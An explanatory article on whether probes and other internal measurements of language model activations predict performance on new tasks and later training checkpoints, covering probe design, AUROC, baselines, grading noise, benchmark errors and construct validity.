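# Do measurements inside an AI model predict how it performs on new tasks and later in training?

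## What is measured, and what counts as a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Developers usually judge such a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and counting how many it gets right. Researchers with access to the network can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. An internal measure is any score that they derive from those numbers, or from mechanisms they have identified inside the network, and treat as evidence of what the model can do. Such a measure could greatly reduce the amount of grading needed. It might also help researchers detect a wrong answer before the model has written it, or an ability before it appears in the model's behaviour.

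The measure must predict performance that nobody used to construct it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals can serve as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Earlier research had a more modest aim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that from 2016 to 2019 researchers catalogued what they could recover from a network's internal numbers, such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Recovering such information is weak evidence that the network will succeed at a task.

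### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after layer *l*

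h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. *Talking Heads* gives an example from two language models, where some layers write features into a small part of the stream and later layers read them out.

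An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. In Ouro, the 2.6-billion-parameter model that Kirin (2026) studied in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, each activation has 2,048 entries, and the model has 48 layers. Unusually, Ouro runs all of its layers four times for every token, so each token has four activations per layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The activations at the last token of a question therefore exist before any of the answer does, and attention has already carried information from the whole question into them. Many attempts to predict success start from these activations.

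### From an activation to a score

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest. They recorded the activation at the last token of each of thousands of trivia questions, let the model answer, and graded the answers. They then averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for questions it got wrong, and subtracted the wrong-answer average from the right-answer average. The result, *w*, is a direction in activation space that points from failure towards success. A new question with activation *h* gets the score

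score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of *w*.

Suppose each activation has just two entries, the right-answer average is (4, 3), and the wrong-answer average is (1, −1). Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with activation (3.5, 2) lies (1, 1) away from the midpoint, so its score is (1×3 + 1×4) / 5 = 1.4. The positive score puts the question on the success side of the midpoint. The score is not a probability and has no fixed scale. Logistic regression, another common linear probe, also computes a weighted sum, but it fits the weights directly to the graded answers and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

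Researchers also have to choose which layer and token position to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a separate linear probe for every combination of a layer and a token position at the end of the prompt. With that many candidates, one will look good on any given set of questions by luck, so the choice needs separate data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserved 10,000 trivia questions only for picking the layer. Probes can also be much larger than a weighted sum. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer that takes in activations from every layer of the model being measured. A larger probe may find more information in the activations, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

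### Three senses of validity

Researchers differ in how they define the criterion, which is the performance that an internal measure is supposed to predict. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues graded a single answer per question, with random sampling switched off. For models still in pretraining, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and used the share that was correct to estimate the success rate. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.18 for a question the model gets right half the time, so some of the probe's apparent error comes from noise in the criterion.

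Psychologists who validate hiring tests have long distinguished concurrent validity from predictive validity. They establish concurrent validity by giving the test to current employees and comparing the results with performance ratings already on file. For predictive validity, they test applicants, wait a year, and compare the results with the ratings that follow. Concurrent validity is no substitute for predictive validity. A probe on a language model has concurrent validity if its average output matches the model's benchmark score at the same time. The probe may be a quicker way to estimate that score, but it also shares the benchmark's flaws. Predictive validity requires a criterion observed later in training or on new tasks. Incremental validity also requires the measure to improve the prediction beyond what information that is easier to get already gives.

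Even within a single answer, a measurement may not come before the outcome it is meant to predict. Kirin at first measured the model's activations over all the text before its final-answer line and treated the result as a forecast. An audit then found that 56% of the gradable answers to one set of logic questions had stated the correct conclusion before that line. A probe on such text may only be checking an answer the model has already given. Kirin's later test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion by that point.

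### Four tests of increasing difficulty

The least demanding test uses new questions from the same task. For example, researchers fit a probe on some trivia questions and try it on others. Even this test can give inflated results if near-copies of the test items end up in the training set. This happened in an earlier paper, where Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random. Keeping all rows from the same question on one side of the split prevents the problem.

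Altered inputs are a harder case. The researcher keeps the task but rewords a problem, changes its names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant sentence, to separate things that always occurred together in the original data. Lee and colleagues give a toy example from translation in which every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors then looks exactly like one that responds to men. The two interpretations make different predictions only for a sentence that breaks the pairing, so only such a sentence can show which is right.

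A new task family differs even more from the data a probe was fitted on. A probe fitted on trivia may have picked up signs of difficulty that are specific to trivia, such as obscure names, which don't help with arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe on trivia and tested it on the countries of cities, birth years, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic and school word problems. The probe failed on the word problems.

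A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Training changes the weights, so the same question produces different activations in a later checkpoint. As a rule of thumb, prediction is harder for later checkpoints than for new tasks, but a short stretch of training may well reduce a probe's accuracy less than a switch from trivia to mathematics.

### Three designs for later checkpoints

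Claims to predict performance "later in training" come from three designs, and they support quite different conclusions.

One design fits probes on a model's early checkpoints and runs them unchanged on later ones, as Liu and colleagues did with OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints. This tests whether the relation between activations and success survives further training. It cannot forecast the performance of a model that does not yet exist, because the probes need the later model's activations. The probes did make evaluation faster, cutting a round on the 7-billion-parameter model from most of an hour to about three minutes.

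Another design uses only measurements taken before extra training to predict a model's score afterward, and the later model serves only to check the prediction. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) uses probe results from a pretrained model's activations to predict how well it performs after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) applies the same design to individual mathematics problems, but uses pass rates and likelihoods instead of activations. Signals available beforehand captured more than half of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 24% to 30% of the predictable variation in how much accuracy improved on each problem. A model that starts out strong on a problem tends to end up strong on it, so a measure can appear to predict later performance when it only reflects the starting level.

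The remaining design times a capability from a precursor, an internal change that comes before the capability shows in behaviour. The question here is when. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, sets out the bookkeeping:

- The event is the first moment at which the model's behaviour crosses a fixed threshold.
- The alarm is the moment at which the forecasting rule fires, and a run gets at most one.
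- The lead time is the training step of the event minus the training step of the alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the capability never arrives.

Measuring the last quantity requires training runs in which the capability cannot form, which Howe had to build deliberately. Without them, a rule that fires in every run would look excellent. Howe also insists on reporting lead time alongside any measure of how well a rule orders the runs. In a set of 30 small transformers, a rule based on training loss ordered the arrival times as accurately as the internal precursor did. But its median warning was 50 training steps, compared with 975 for the precursor, so it was detecting the event more or less as it happened.

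A probe can find the right answer inside a model before the model is able to give it, so the probe's success does not show when the model gains that ability. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes could extract the correct output from checkpoints that could not yet produce it. The checkpoints contained the information, but the probes could learn to use it in a way the model could not.

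### Ranking and level

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success scores above every failure. The table shows the scores that two invented probes give to the same six questions. Three are successes and three are failures, so there are nine pairs to compare.

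| Question | Outcome | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | success | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 3 | success | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 4 | failure | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 5 | failure | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 6 | failure | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Probe A orders eight of the nine pairs correctly. Its one mistake is to put question 3 below question 4, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Probe B orders all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1. But using probe B to estimate the model's benchmark score gives 90%, when the model got half the questions right. Probe A's estimate is off by two points.

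AUROC does not reflect this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. This makes it suitable for a difference-of-means probe, whose scores have no natural scale, and sufficient for deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model, but not for estimating how good a model is. Liu and colleagues saw this failure in real probes when they damaged a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights. The true average fell to 0.292 and the predicted average fell only to 0.456, while AUROC stayed at about 0.75. A claim about the level of performance therefore also needs a measure of error in that level, such as the mean squared error they report.

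### What an internal measure has to beat

The most important comparison is with a predictor that uses only the text of the question. A predictor that recognises hard questions will do well without access to the model's activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate embedding model, a network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to convert each question into 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses a simpler predictor based on which words occur in the question and how rare they are.

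*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a predictor can score using task difficulty alone. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor scores the failure higher in 81 pairs, lower in one, and the same in 18, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score. Comparing successes with failures on the same task therefore removes the effect of task difficulty.

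Another baseline is the model's stated confidence. Researchers ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, to answer correctly, and use the reply as the score. Kirin uses a related baseline, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it produced. For claims about training, the baseline is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text and which developers already track throughout training.

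How much a measurement adds to a prediction depends on what the baseline already includes. On 599 logic questions, Kirin found that adding activations to a baseline of features such as answer length and token probability raised AUROC by 0.095. When the baseline also included prompt length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.032, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The remaining controls concern the probe. A network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer, and a probe can learn from that. The probe's score on such a network shows how well it can do without any training of the model. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, ran this check on eight language models that processed technical drawings as text. They scored their probes with macro-F1, which accounts for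 both missed cases and false positives in each class and averages over the classes. Probes that classified whole drawings as under-, well- or over-constrained scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the trained models, only slightly above the 0.68 to 0.69 they scored on untrained networks. For relations between pairs of shapes, such as parallel or tangent, training raised the score by far more, between 0.17 and 0.22.

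Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and change the labels. The real task is to label each word with its part of speech. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label from the same set of 45 and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have reached much of its real-task score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang present this check as a complement to testing probes on random, untrained networks, which shows how much of a score is possible without training the model.

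*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that controls are needed but objects to this design. Giving each word a fixed random label makes the task artificial, because "love" could be a noun or a verb but never both, and a probe that only memorises would perform best. A control is more informative when it mimics a shortcut that the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, because states from early positions succeeded more often. One of its controls therefore shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, and selectivity is the AUROC of the real probe minus that of the control probe. An equivalent control for probes that predict correct answers would shuffle the grades among questions of similar topic and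 length. A probe that had learned only which topics are hard would then do no better than its control.

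## How errors in the benchmark distort the measured prediction

All of these comparisons assume that the grades are right. But some answer keys are wrong, some questions are ambiguous or appeared in the model's training data along with their answers, and graders make mistakes. Errors unrelated to what a probe can read in the activations make its predictions look worse than they are, while errors the probe can learn make them look better.

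### Noise in the grades

The theory of unrelated errors grew out of a dispute about heredity. The statistician Karl Pearson had found correlations of about 0.5 between pairs of brothers, for physical and mental traits alike. In 1904, as Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, the psychologist Charles Spearman objected that errors of measurement had lowered the figure for mental traits, and put the true correlation at 0.8. Spearman's formula is

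observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure × reliability of criterion).

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from real differences between the things measured:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise).

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks, an effect called attenuation.

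Suppose a model's true success rates across a set of questions average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.09. A researcher estimates each rate from *n* sampled answers. For a question with success rate *p*, the estimate has noise variance p(1 − p)/n. The average of p² is 0.5² + 0.09 = 0.34, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16, and the average noise variance is 0.16/n. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so the internal measure counts as perfectly reliable in this example.

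| Sampled answers per question | Noise variance | Reliability of criterion | A true correlation of 0.6 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.0032 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Two studies of equally good probes could therefore report 0.36 and 0.59 only because one of them sampled more answers.

Switching off random sampling removes this noise, but the model's answers still depend on how the researcher words the prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave language models the same multiple-choice questions under 16 prompts, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. Results from a single prompt measured how hard each question was for a model with a reliability of at most 0.65. At a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.48.

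Human ratings can be far noisier. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models used as judges with human ratings averaged by occupation. When the researchers split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at only 0.049, which implies a reliability of about 0.093 for the full averages. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with those averages would be only about √0.093 = 0.30. The 0.093 estimate is uncertain, but a correlation of 0.25 with ratings this noisy would not be evidence that a judge is bad. For broader families of occupations, the reliability was 0.731.

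### Correcting for the noise

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in Spearman's formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. Pearson complained at the time that this could produce correlations above 1. Spearman attributed such values to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1.

Li and Ni compared two scores of how difficult training images are, separately for each of 100 image classes. Correcting the correlation for the scores' unreliability put it outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest magnitude was about 24,000. The correction can give enormous values because it divides by the estimated reliabilities, some of which were close to zero. Li and Ni proved that its expected squared error is infinite even when researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs. Their alternative corrects only if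 both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Using all 50,000 images, it raised a correlation of 0.64 to 0.88.

A corrected figure is useful only for theoretical questions, because correction does not change a measure's predictive power, as Schumacker points out in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. For language models, sampling more answers is usually better than correcting. It takes more computing time but requires no assumptions about the noise. The correction is exact only for ordinary correlations, and AUROC needs a separate formula. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the correction to rank correlations as an approximation.

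### Grades flipped at random

Suppose half the answers are truly correct, and the grader reverses each grade with probability ε, regardless of the question. Let *A* be the probe's true AUROC, and draw one recorded success and one recorded failure:

- With probability (1 − ε)², both grades are right, and the recorded success scores higher with probability *A*.
- With probability 2ε(1 − ε), one grade is wrong. The two answers are then really both successes or both failures, so the chance is one half.
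- With probability ε², both grades are wrong, and the chance is 1 − *A*.

Multiplying and adding gives

observed AUROC = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true AUROC.

If one grade in ten is wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.78. A better probe still gets a higher score as long as fewer than half the grades are wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors independent of the measure may pull AUROC toward 0.5 but do not systematically favour any method.

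The damage is greater when successes and failures are unequal in number. Take 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and reverse one grade in ten. The grader now records 90 of the successes as failures, alongside 90 real failures, so half of the recorded failures are false. A result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) covers this case. Let *d* be the share of real successes among recorded successes, minus their share among recorded failures. Then

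observed AUROC = d × true AUROC + (1 − d)/2.

Here *d* is 810/820 − 90/180 = 0.49. A true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.67, and a probe that ranked every answer perfectly would score only 0.74.

### When the model solves nearly everything

Many older benchmarks are now in roughly this state. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, audited samples from fifteen of them. They gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 27 of 300 school word problems from the SVAMP benchmark as badly written and corrected the answer key for three more. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' recorded failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. The models dated from January 2025. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes on the same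 questions, so faulty questions and keys probably account for a larger share of their recorded failures.

A high success rate also leaves less variation to predict, a problem known as range restriction. Suppose a measure correlates at 0.6 with success rates on a varied set of questions. If the measure varies half as much on an easier set, while the slope of the relation and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.35.

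Range restriction also increases the effect of noise. If true success rates average 0.95 with a variance of 0.002, five sampled answers per question give a reliability of 0.18 instead of 0.74. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.25. With fifty answers per question, it would appear as 0.50. Rare failures don't by themselves lower AUROC, but they leave few failures to estimate it from, and many of those may be errors in the answer key.

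After the cleaning, Vendrow and colleagues still found real failures on most of the tasks, even among the best models, so there are still failures to predict. Some followed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. A useful internal measure should identify such questions, but researchers can only check this once they have removed the faulty ones.

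### Errors that a probe can learn

One SVAMP question describes 14 bags holding equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asks how many bags there are. The answer is 14, but the key gives 2, which is 28 divided by 14. If a benchmark had many such errors, its grading would count careless division as correct, and a probe trained on those grades would learn to predict when the model divides carelessly.

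Contaminated questions, which the model saw in training, have a similar effect. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to ten of the others, so the benchmark records 60 successes. One probe detects only whether the model can work out the answer. Another also responds to signs that the model has seen the question before, so it predicts every recorded grade correctly. Each probe gives a score of 1 to questions it predicts the model will get right and 0 to the rest.

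| Probe | AUROC on the benchmark's grades | AUROC on ability to work out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detects ability only | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Also detects familiar questions | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A researcher who used the benchmark to choose between them would pick the worse one. New questions from the same benchmark would not reveal the mistake if the same share of those questions were contaminated. Random errors could not have reversed the order in this way.

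Biased graders have distorted measured prediction in practice. Santilli and colleagues tested eight ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct, under seven grading methods. Some graders scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to penalise long answers. Under those graders, answer length alone did about as well as serious methods. When another language model judged correctness instead, length ranked last. The ranking of probes also changed considerably with the grader. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same problem in research on detecting false statements by language models, where answer length alone could match complex detectors.

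Language-model judges agreed better with people in a check of 450 answers, but Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both judges the answers and produces the measure, its mistakes may affect both the grades and the measure. Exact-match grading avoids the length problem more simply because it compares only a final number or option letter with the key. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) relies on this protection but says it can fail. An answer that the grader can't match to any option counts as wrong, so if long answers go unmatched more often, length predicts the grades again.

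Prompting can also make a model perform below its ability. In Li and Ni's tests on 2,365 science questions, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. With two worked examples directly before each question, Llama trailed by 16.6 points. Llama's drop disappeared when the examples came as earlier turns of a chat. If a format like this causes failures mainly on certain kinds of question, a probe can learn which kinds, and it would then predict scores in that format well but still be wrong about what the model can do.

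### The argument from a second criterion

If the benchmark is faulty, researchers can check the measure against other evidence. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which have no fully trustworthy criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. For example, people first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They now trust the readings over touch because different observers agree on them and every sample of a material gives nearly the same melting point.

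An internal measure might earn trust in the same way, by predicting success on a separate task or at a later checkpoint. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Researchers fit the measure to benchmark grades that reflect both ability and faults.
2. They fix every choice, including the layer and the direction, before they look at the new criterion.
3. The new criterion depends at least partly on the same ability.
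4. The measure predicts the new criterion better than question text and other cheap information do.
5. The faults in the benchmark are unrelated to the faults in the new criterion.
6. Therefore the measure reflects the shared ability at least in part, and not just the benchmark's faults.

Researchers control premise 2 and can test premise 4 with the baselines already described. Premise 5 is the one that most often goes unchecked. To see how much depends on it, write the benchmark grades as T + F and the new criterion as T + G, where *T* is ability and *F* and *G* are faults unrelated to it. Let the measure be aT + bF plus independent noise. Then

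covariance of measure and new criterion = a × variance of T + b × covariance of F and G.

If the faults are unrelated, the last term is zero, and the measure can predict the new criterion only if *a* is above zero. If they are related, a measure with no information about ability (*a* = 0) can still predict the new criterion. Suppose faults make up 20% of the variance in each set of grades and correlate with each other at 0.8. A measure that detects only the benchmark's faults would then correlate at 0.45 with the benchmark and 0.36 with the new criterion, so it would look like a modest measure that transfers well.

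Cronbach and Meehl imagined a creativity test that correlates at 0.60 with performance on laboratory problems. Squaring the correlation suggests that at least 36% of the variance in the test reflects creativity. They called this estimate tentative because the test might also overlap with the part of laboratory performance that has nothing to do with creativity.

### Do the two criteria share errors?

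The answer depends on what changes between them.

| New criterion | Faults it may share with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Same questions at a later checkpoint | Answer key, grader, prompt format, contaminated questions |
| Same questions with new names or numbers | Grader, prompt format, unclear wording |
| New questions written in the same way | Grader, prompt format, shortcuts in how people wrote the questions |
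| A different kind of task | Grader and prompt format, if researchers reuse them; source material, if the benchmarks overlap |

Grading a later checkpoint on the same questions tests prediction over time, but it gives a measure only weak support, because the answer key still contains every error and further training may have exposed the model to more of the questions. If a measure was fitted on a doubtful benchmark, predicting results on a different task with a different grader is much better evidence.

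Benchmarks with different names can overlap. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Of these, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 7.7% took all their questions from another one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell how noisy the scores are. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers, but the reuse is too common for small classification errors to explain it.

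Benchmarks with no questions in common may still allow the same shortcut. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee and colleagues note that, in popular datasets for this task, models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Training a probe on one such dataset and testing it on another would therefore provide little evidence about whether it detects inference.

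One way to test for shared errors is to take the measure and the grades from separate runs. Li and Ni found that when their two image-difficulty scores came from the same training run, the scores' errors correlated at 0.28. This inflates the apparent agreement between the scores, so they recomputed the correlation using scores from different runs. For a language model, a researcher could record activations under one wording of the prompt and grade the answers under another. If the prediction becomes much less accurate, some of its original accuracy may have come from the shared wording, though the added noise will also lower accuracy a little.

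A more direct test uses questions whose answer key an audit has corrected, and checks whether the probe's scores follow the old key or the corrected one. A probe that follows the old key has learned the benchmark's errors. Audits miss some errors, however. Vendrow and colleagues read only questions that at least one model got wrong, so their method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key. The models and the benchmark share these errors, which are especially likely to remain in a new criterion.

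Checking what the measure fails to predict also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two requirements from psychology to benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and their scores should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). By the same reasoning, a probe for mathematical ability should predict success on new mathematics problems much better than it predicts answer length or whether a question was in the training data.

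A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations: the test does not measure the trait, the theory linking the trait to the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test. The trivia probe's failure on school word problems could fit either of the first two, since the two tasks might have no ability in common for it to detect. The experiment would be a poor test if the grades on the new task were noisy or spanned a narrow range. Researchers can rule out both problems if they estimate that the grades are highly reliable and find that success rates vary widely.

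## Predicting success before the model answers

With reliable grades, researchers can test how well they can predict a model's success after it reads a question but before it starts to answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues gave a language model an extra output that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and trained it on many answers graded right or wrong. They also trained the model to state a percentage in words, hoping this would help greatly on unfamiliar kinds of question, but they did not find a large benefit.

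Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict, from the name of a person or thing, the share of questions about it that a model would answer correctly. They left the model unchanged, put each of 3,472 names into the sentence "This document describes …", and gave the probe the average of the activations from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. On names kept out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. The number of views of the name's Wikipedia page correlated with the shares at only 0.25 to 0.32. The shares are noisy because there were only about five questions per name, so the true correlations are probably higher.

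### How researchers build a success probe

Later work moved from names to whole questions. The recipe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, by Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, is typical:

1. Put each question into the model's chat format, which ends with a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's.
2. Run this prompt through the network once and store the activation at every layer for each of those closing tokens.
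3. Let the model answer several times with random sampling. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the key.
4. Turn the grades into a target. This can be the success rate, or a yes-or-no outcome such as whether the most common of five answers is right (a majority vote).
5. Fit a separate linear probe for every combination of layer and token.
6. Keep the combination that predicts best on validation questions, a fifth of the original training data.
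7. Score the test questions once, with everything fixed.

For success rates, the fitting step is ridge regression. If *h* is the stored activation for a question and *s* its estimated success rate, the probe's weights *w* are those that minimise

sum over questions of (s − w · h)² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights. An activation has thousands of entries and some of the training sets have only a few hundred questions, so without a penalty the probe could fit the training grades perfectly and learn nothing general. The researchers also use the validation questions to choose α. For yes-or-no outcomes they use logistic regression with the same kind of penalty, then rescale its output on the validation questions so it can be used as a probability.

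Layer 21 was chosen for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The AUROC fell from 0.891 on the validation questions used to choose the layer to 0.846 on the 5,000 test questions.

### Mathematics and code

The mathematics questions came from MATH, a large set of competition problems; GSM8K, a set of school word problems; and two American competitions, the AMC and the much harder AIME. The programming tasks came from LiveCodeBench. The models included several from the Qwen2.5 family; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to reason at length; and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates by sampling fifty answers per question from the Qwen models but only five from GPT-OSS-20B, which costs more to run.

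On MATH, the linear probe predicted majority-vote success for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.761 for the word-frequency baseline. On GSM8K, the probe scored 0.784 and the baseline 0.568. The baseline plausibly did better on MATH because MATH covers many topics, which the vocabulary helps identify, while GSM8K's school word problems are worded much alike.

The programming results are more mixed. The criterion there was whether any of five attempts solved the task.

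| Model | Probe | Word-frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

A difference of 0.02 could easily be chance with 341 test tasks, but for the DeepSeek model there is no sign that the activations added anything. A small neural network used as a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored only 0.56. The model had solved about one in seven of the 458 training tasks, and a flexible probe can be very inaccurate when trained on so few examples.

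Word counts are also a weak baseline because they don't distinguish an easy question from a hard one that uses the same vocabulary. These results therefore show that the activations contain information beyond word frequencies, but a good text embedding might narrow the gap.

### Human difficulty and the model's own

A probe that predicts success may be measuring how hard a question is for anyone, or how hard it is for this particular model. The two can be compared on about 4,000 AMC problems that have difficulty scores based on the results of the secondary-school students who sat the competition. The scores come from item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each problem's difficulty together. The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between predicted and actual values.

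| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: words | Own success rate: probe | Own success rate: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

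The activations predict what students find hard better than they predict what the model finds hard. Part of the difference comes from noise, since each difficulty score is based on many students, while each of GPT-OSS-20B's success rates is based on only five answers. But the Qwen models had fifty answers per question and their gap is still over 0.2, most of which noise in the grades can't account for.

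Difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for students. At every effort level, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did. As effort rose, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty dropped from about 0.65 to 0.45, while the length of the model's reasoning tracked human difficulty more closely. The model wrote at length on problems that students find hard, including many that it reliably solves, so long reasoning is poor evidence that the model is likely to fail.

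### Why the score falls with more reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets in the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that moving from low to high effort lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. It also reports that accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0%, but that is for MATH alone, where the AUROC did not fall. These figures therefore don't show that the probe gets worse where reasoning improves accuracy.

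| Dataset | Accuracy, low → high | Failures in test set at high effort | Probe AUROC, low → high | Word-frequency AUROC, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% → 92.0% | about 400 | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.771 → 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% → 94.4% | about 74 | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.670 → 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 2 | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.602 → 0.339 |
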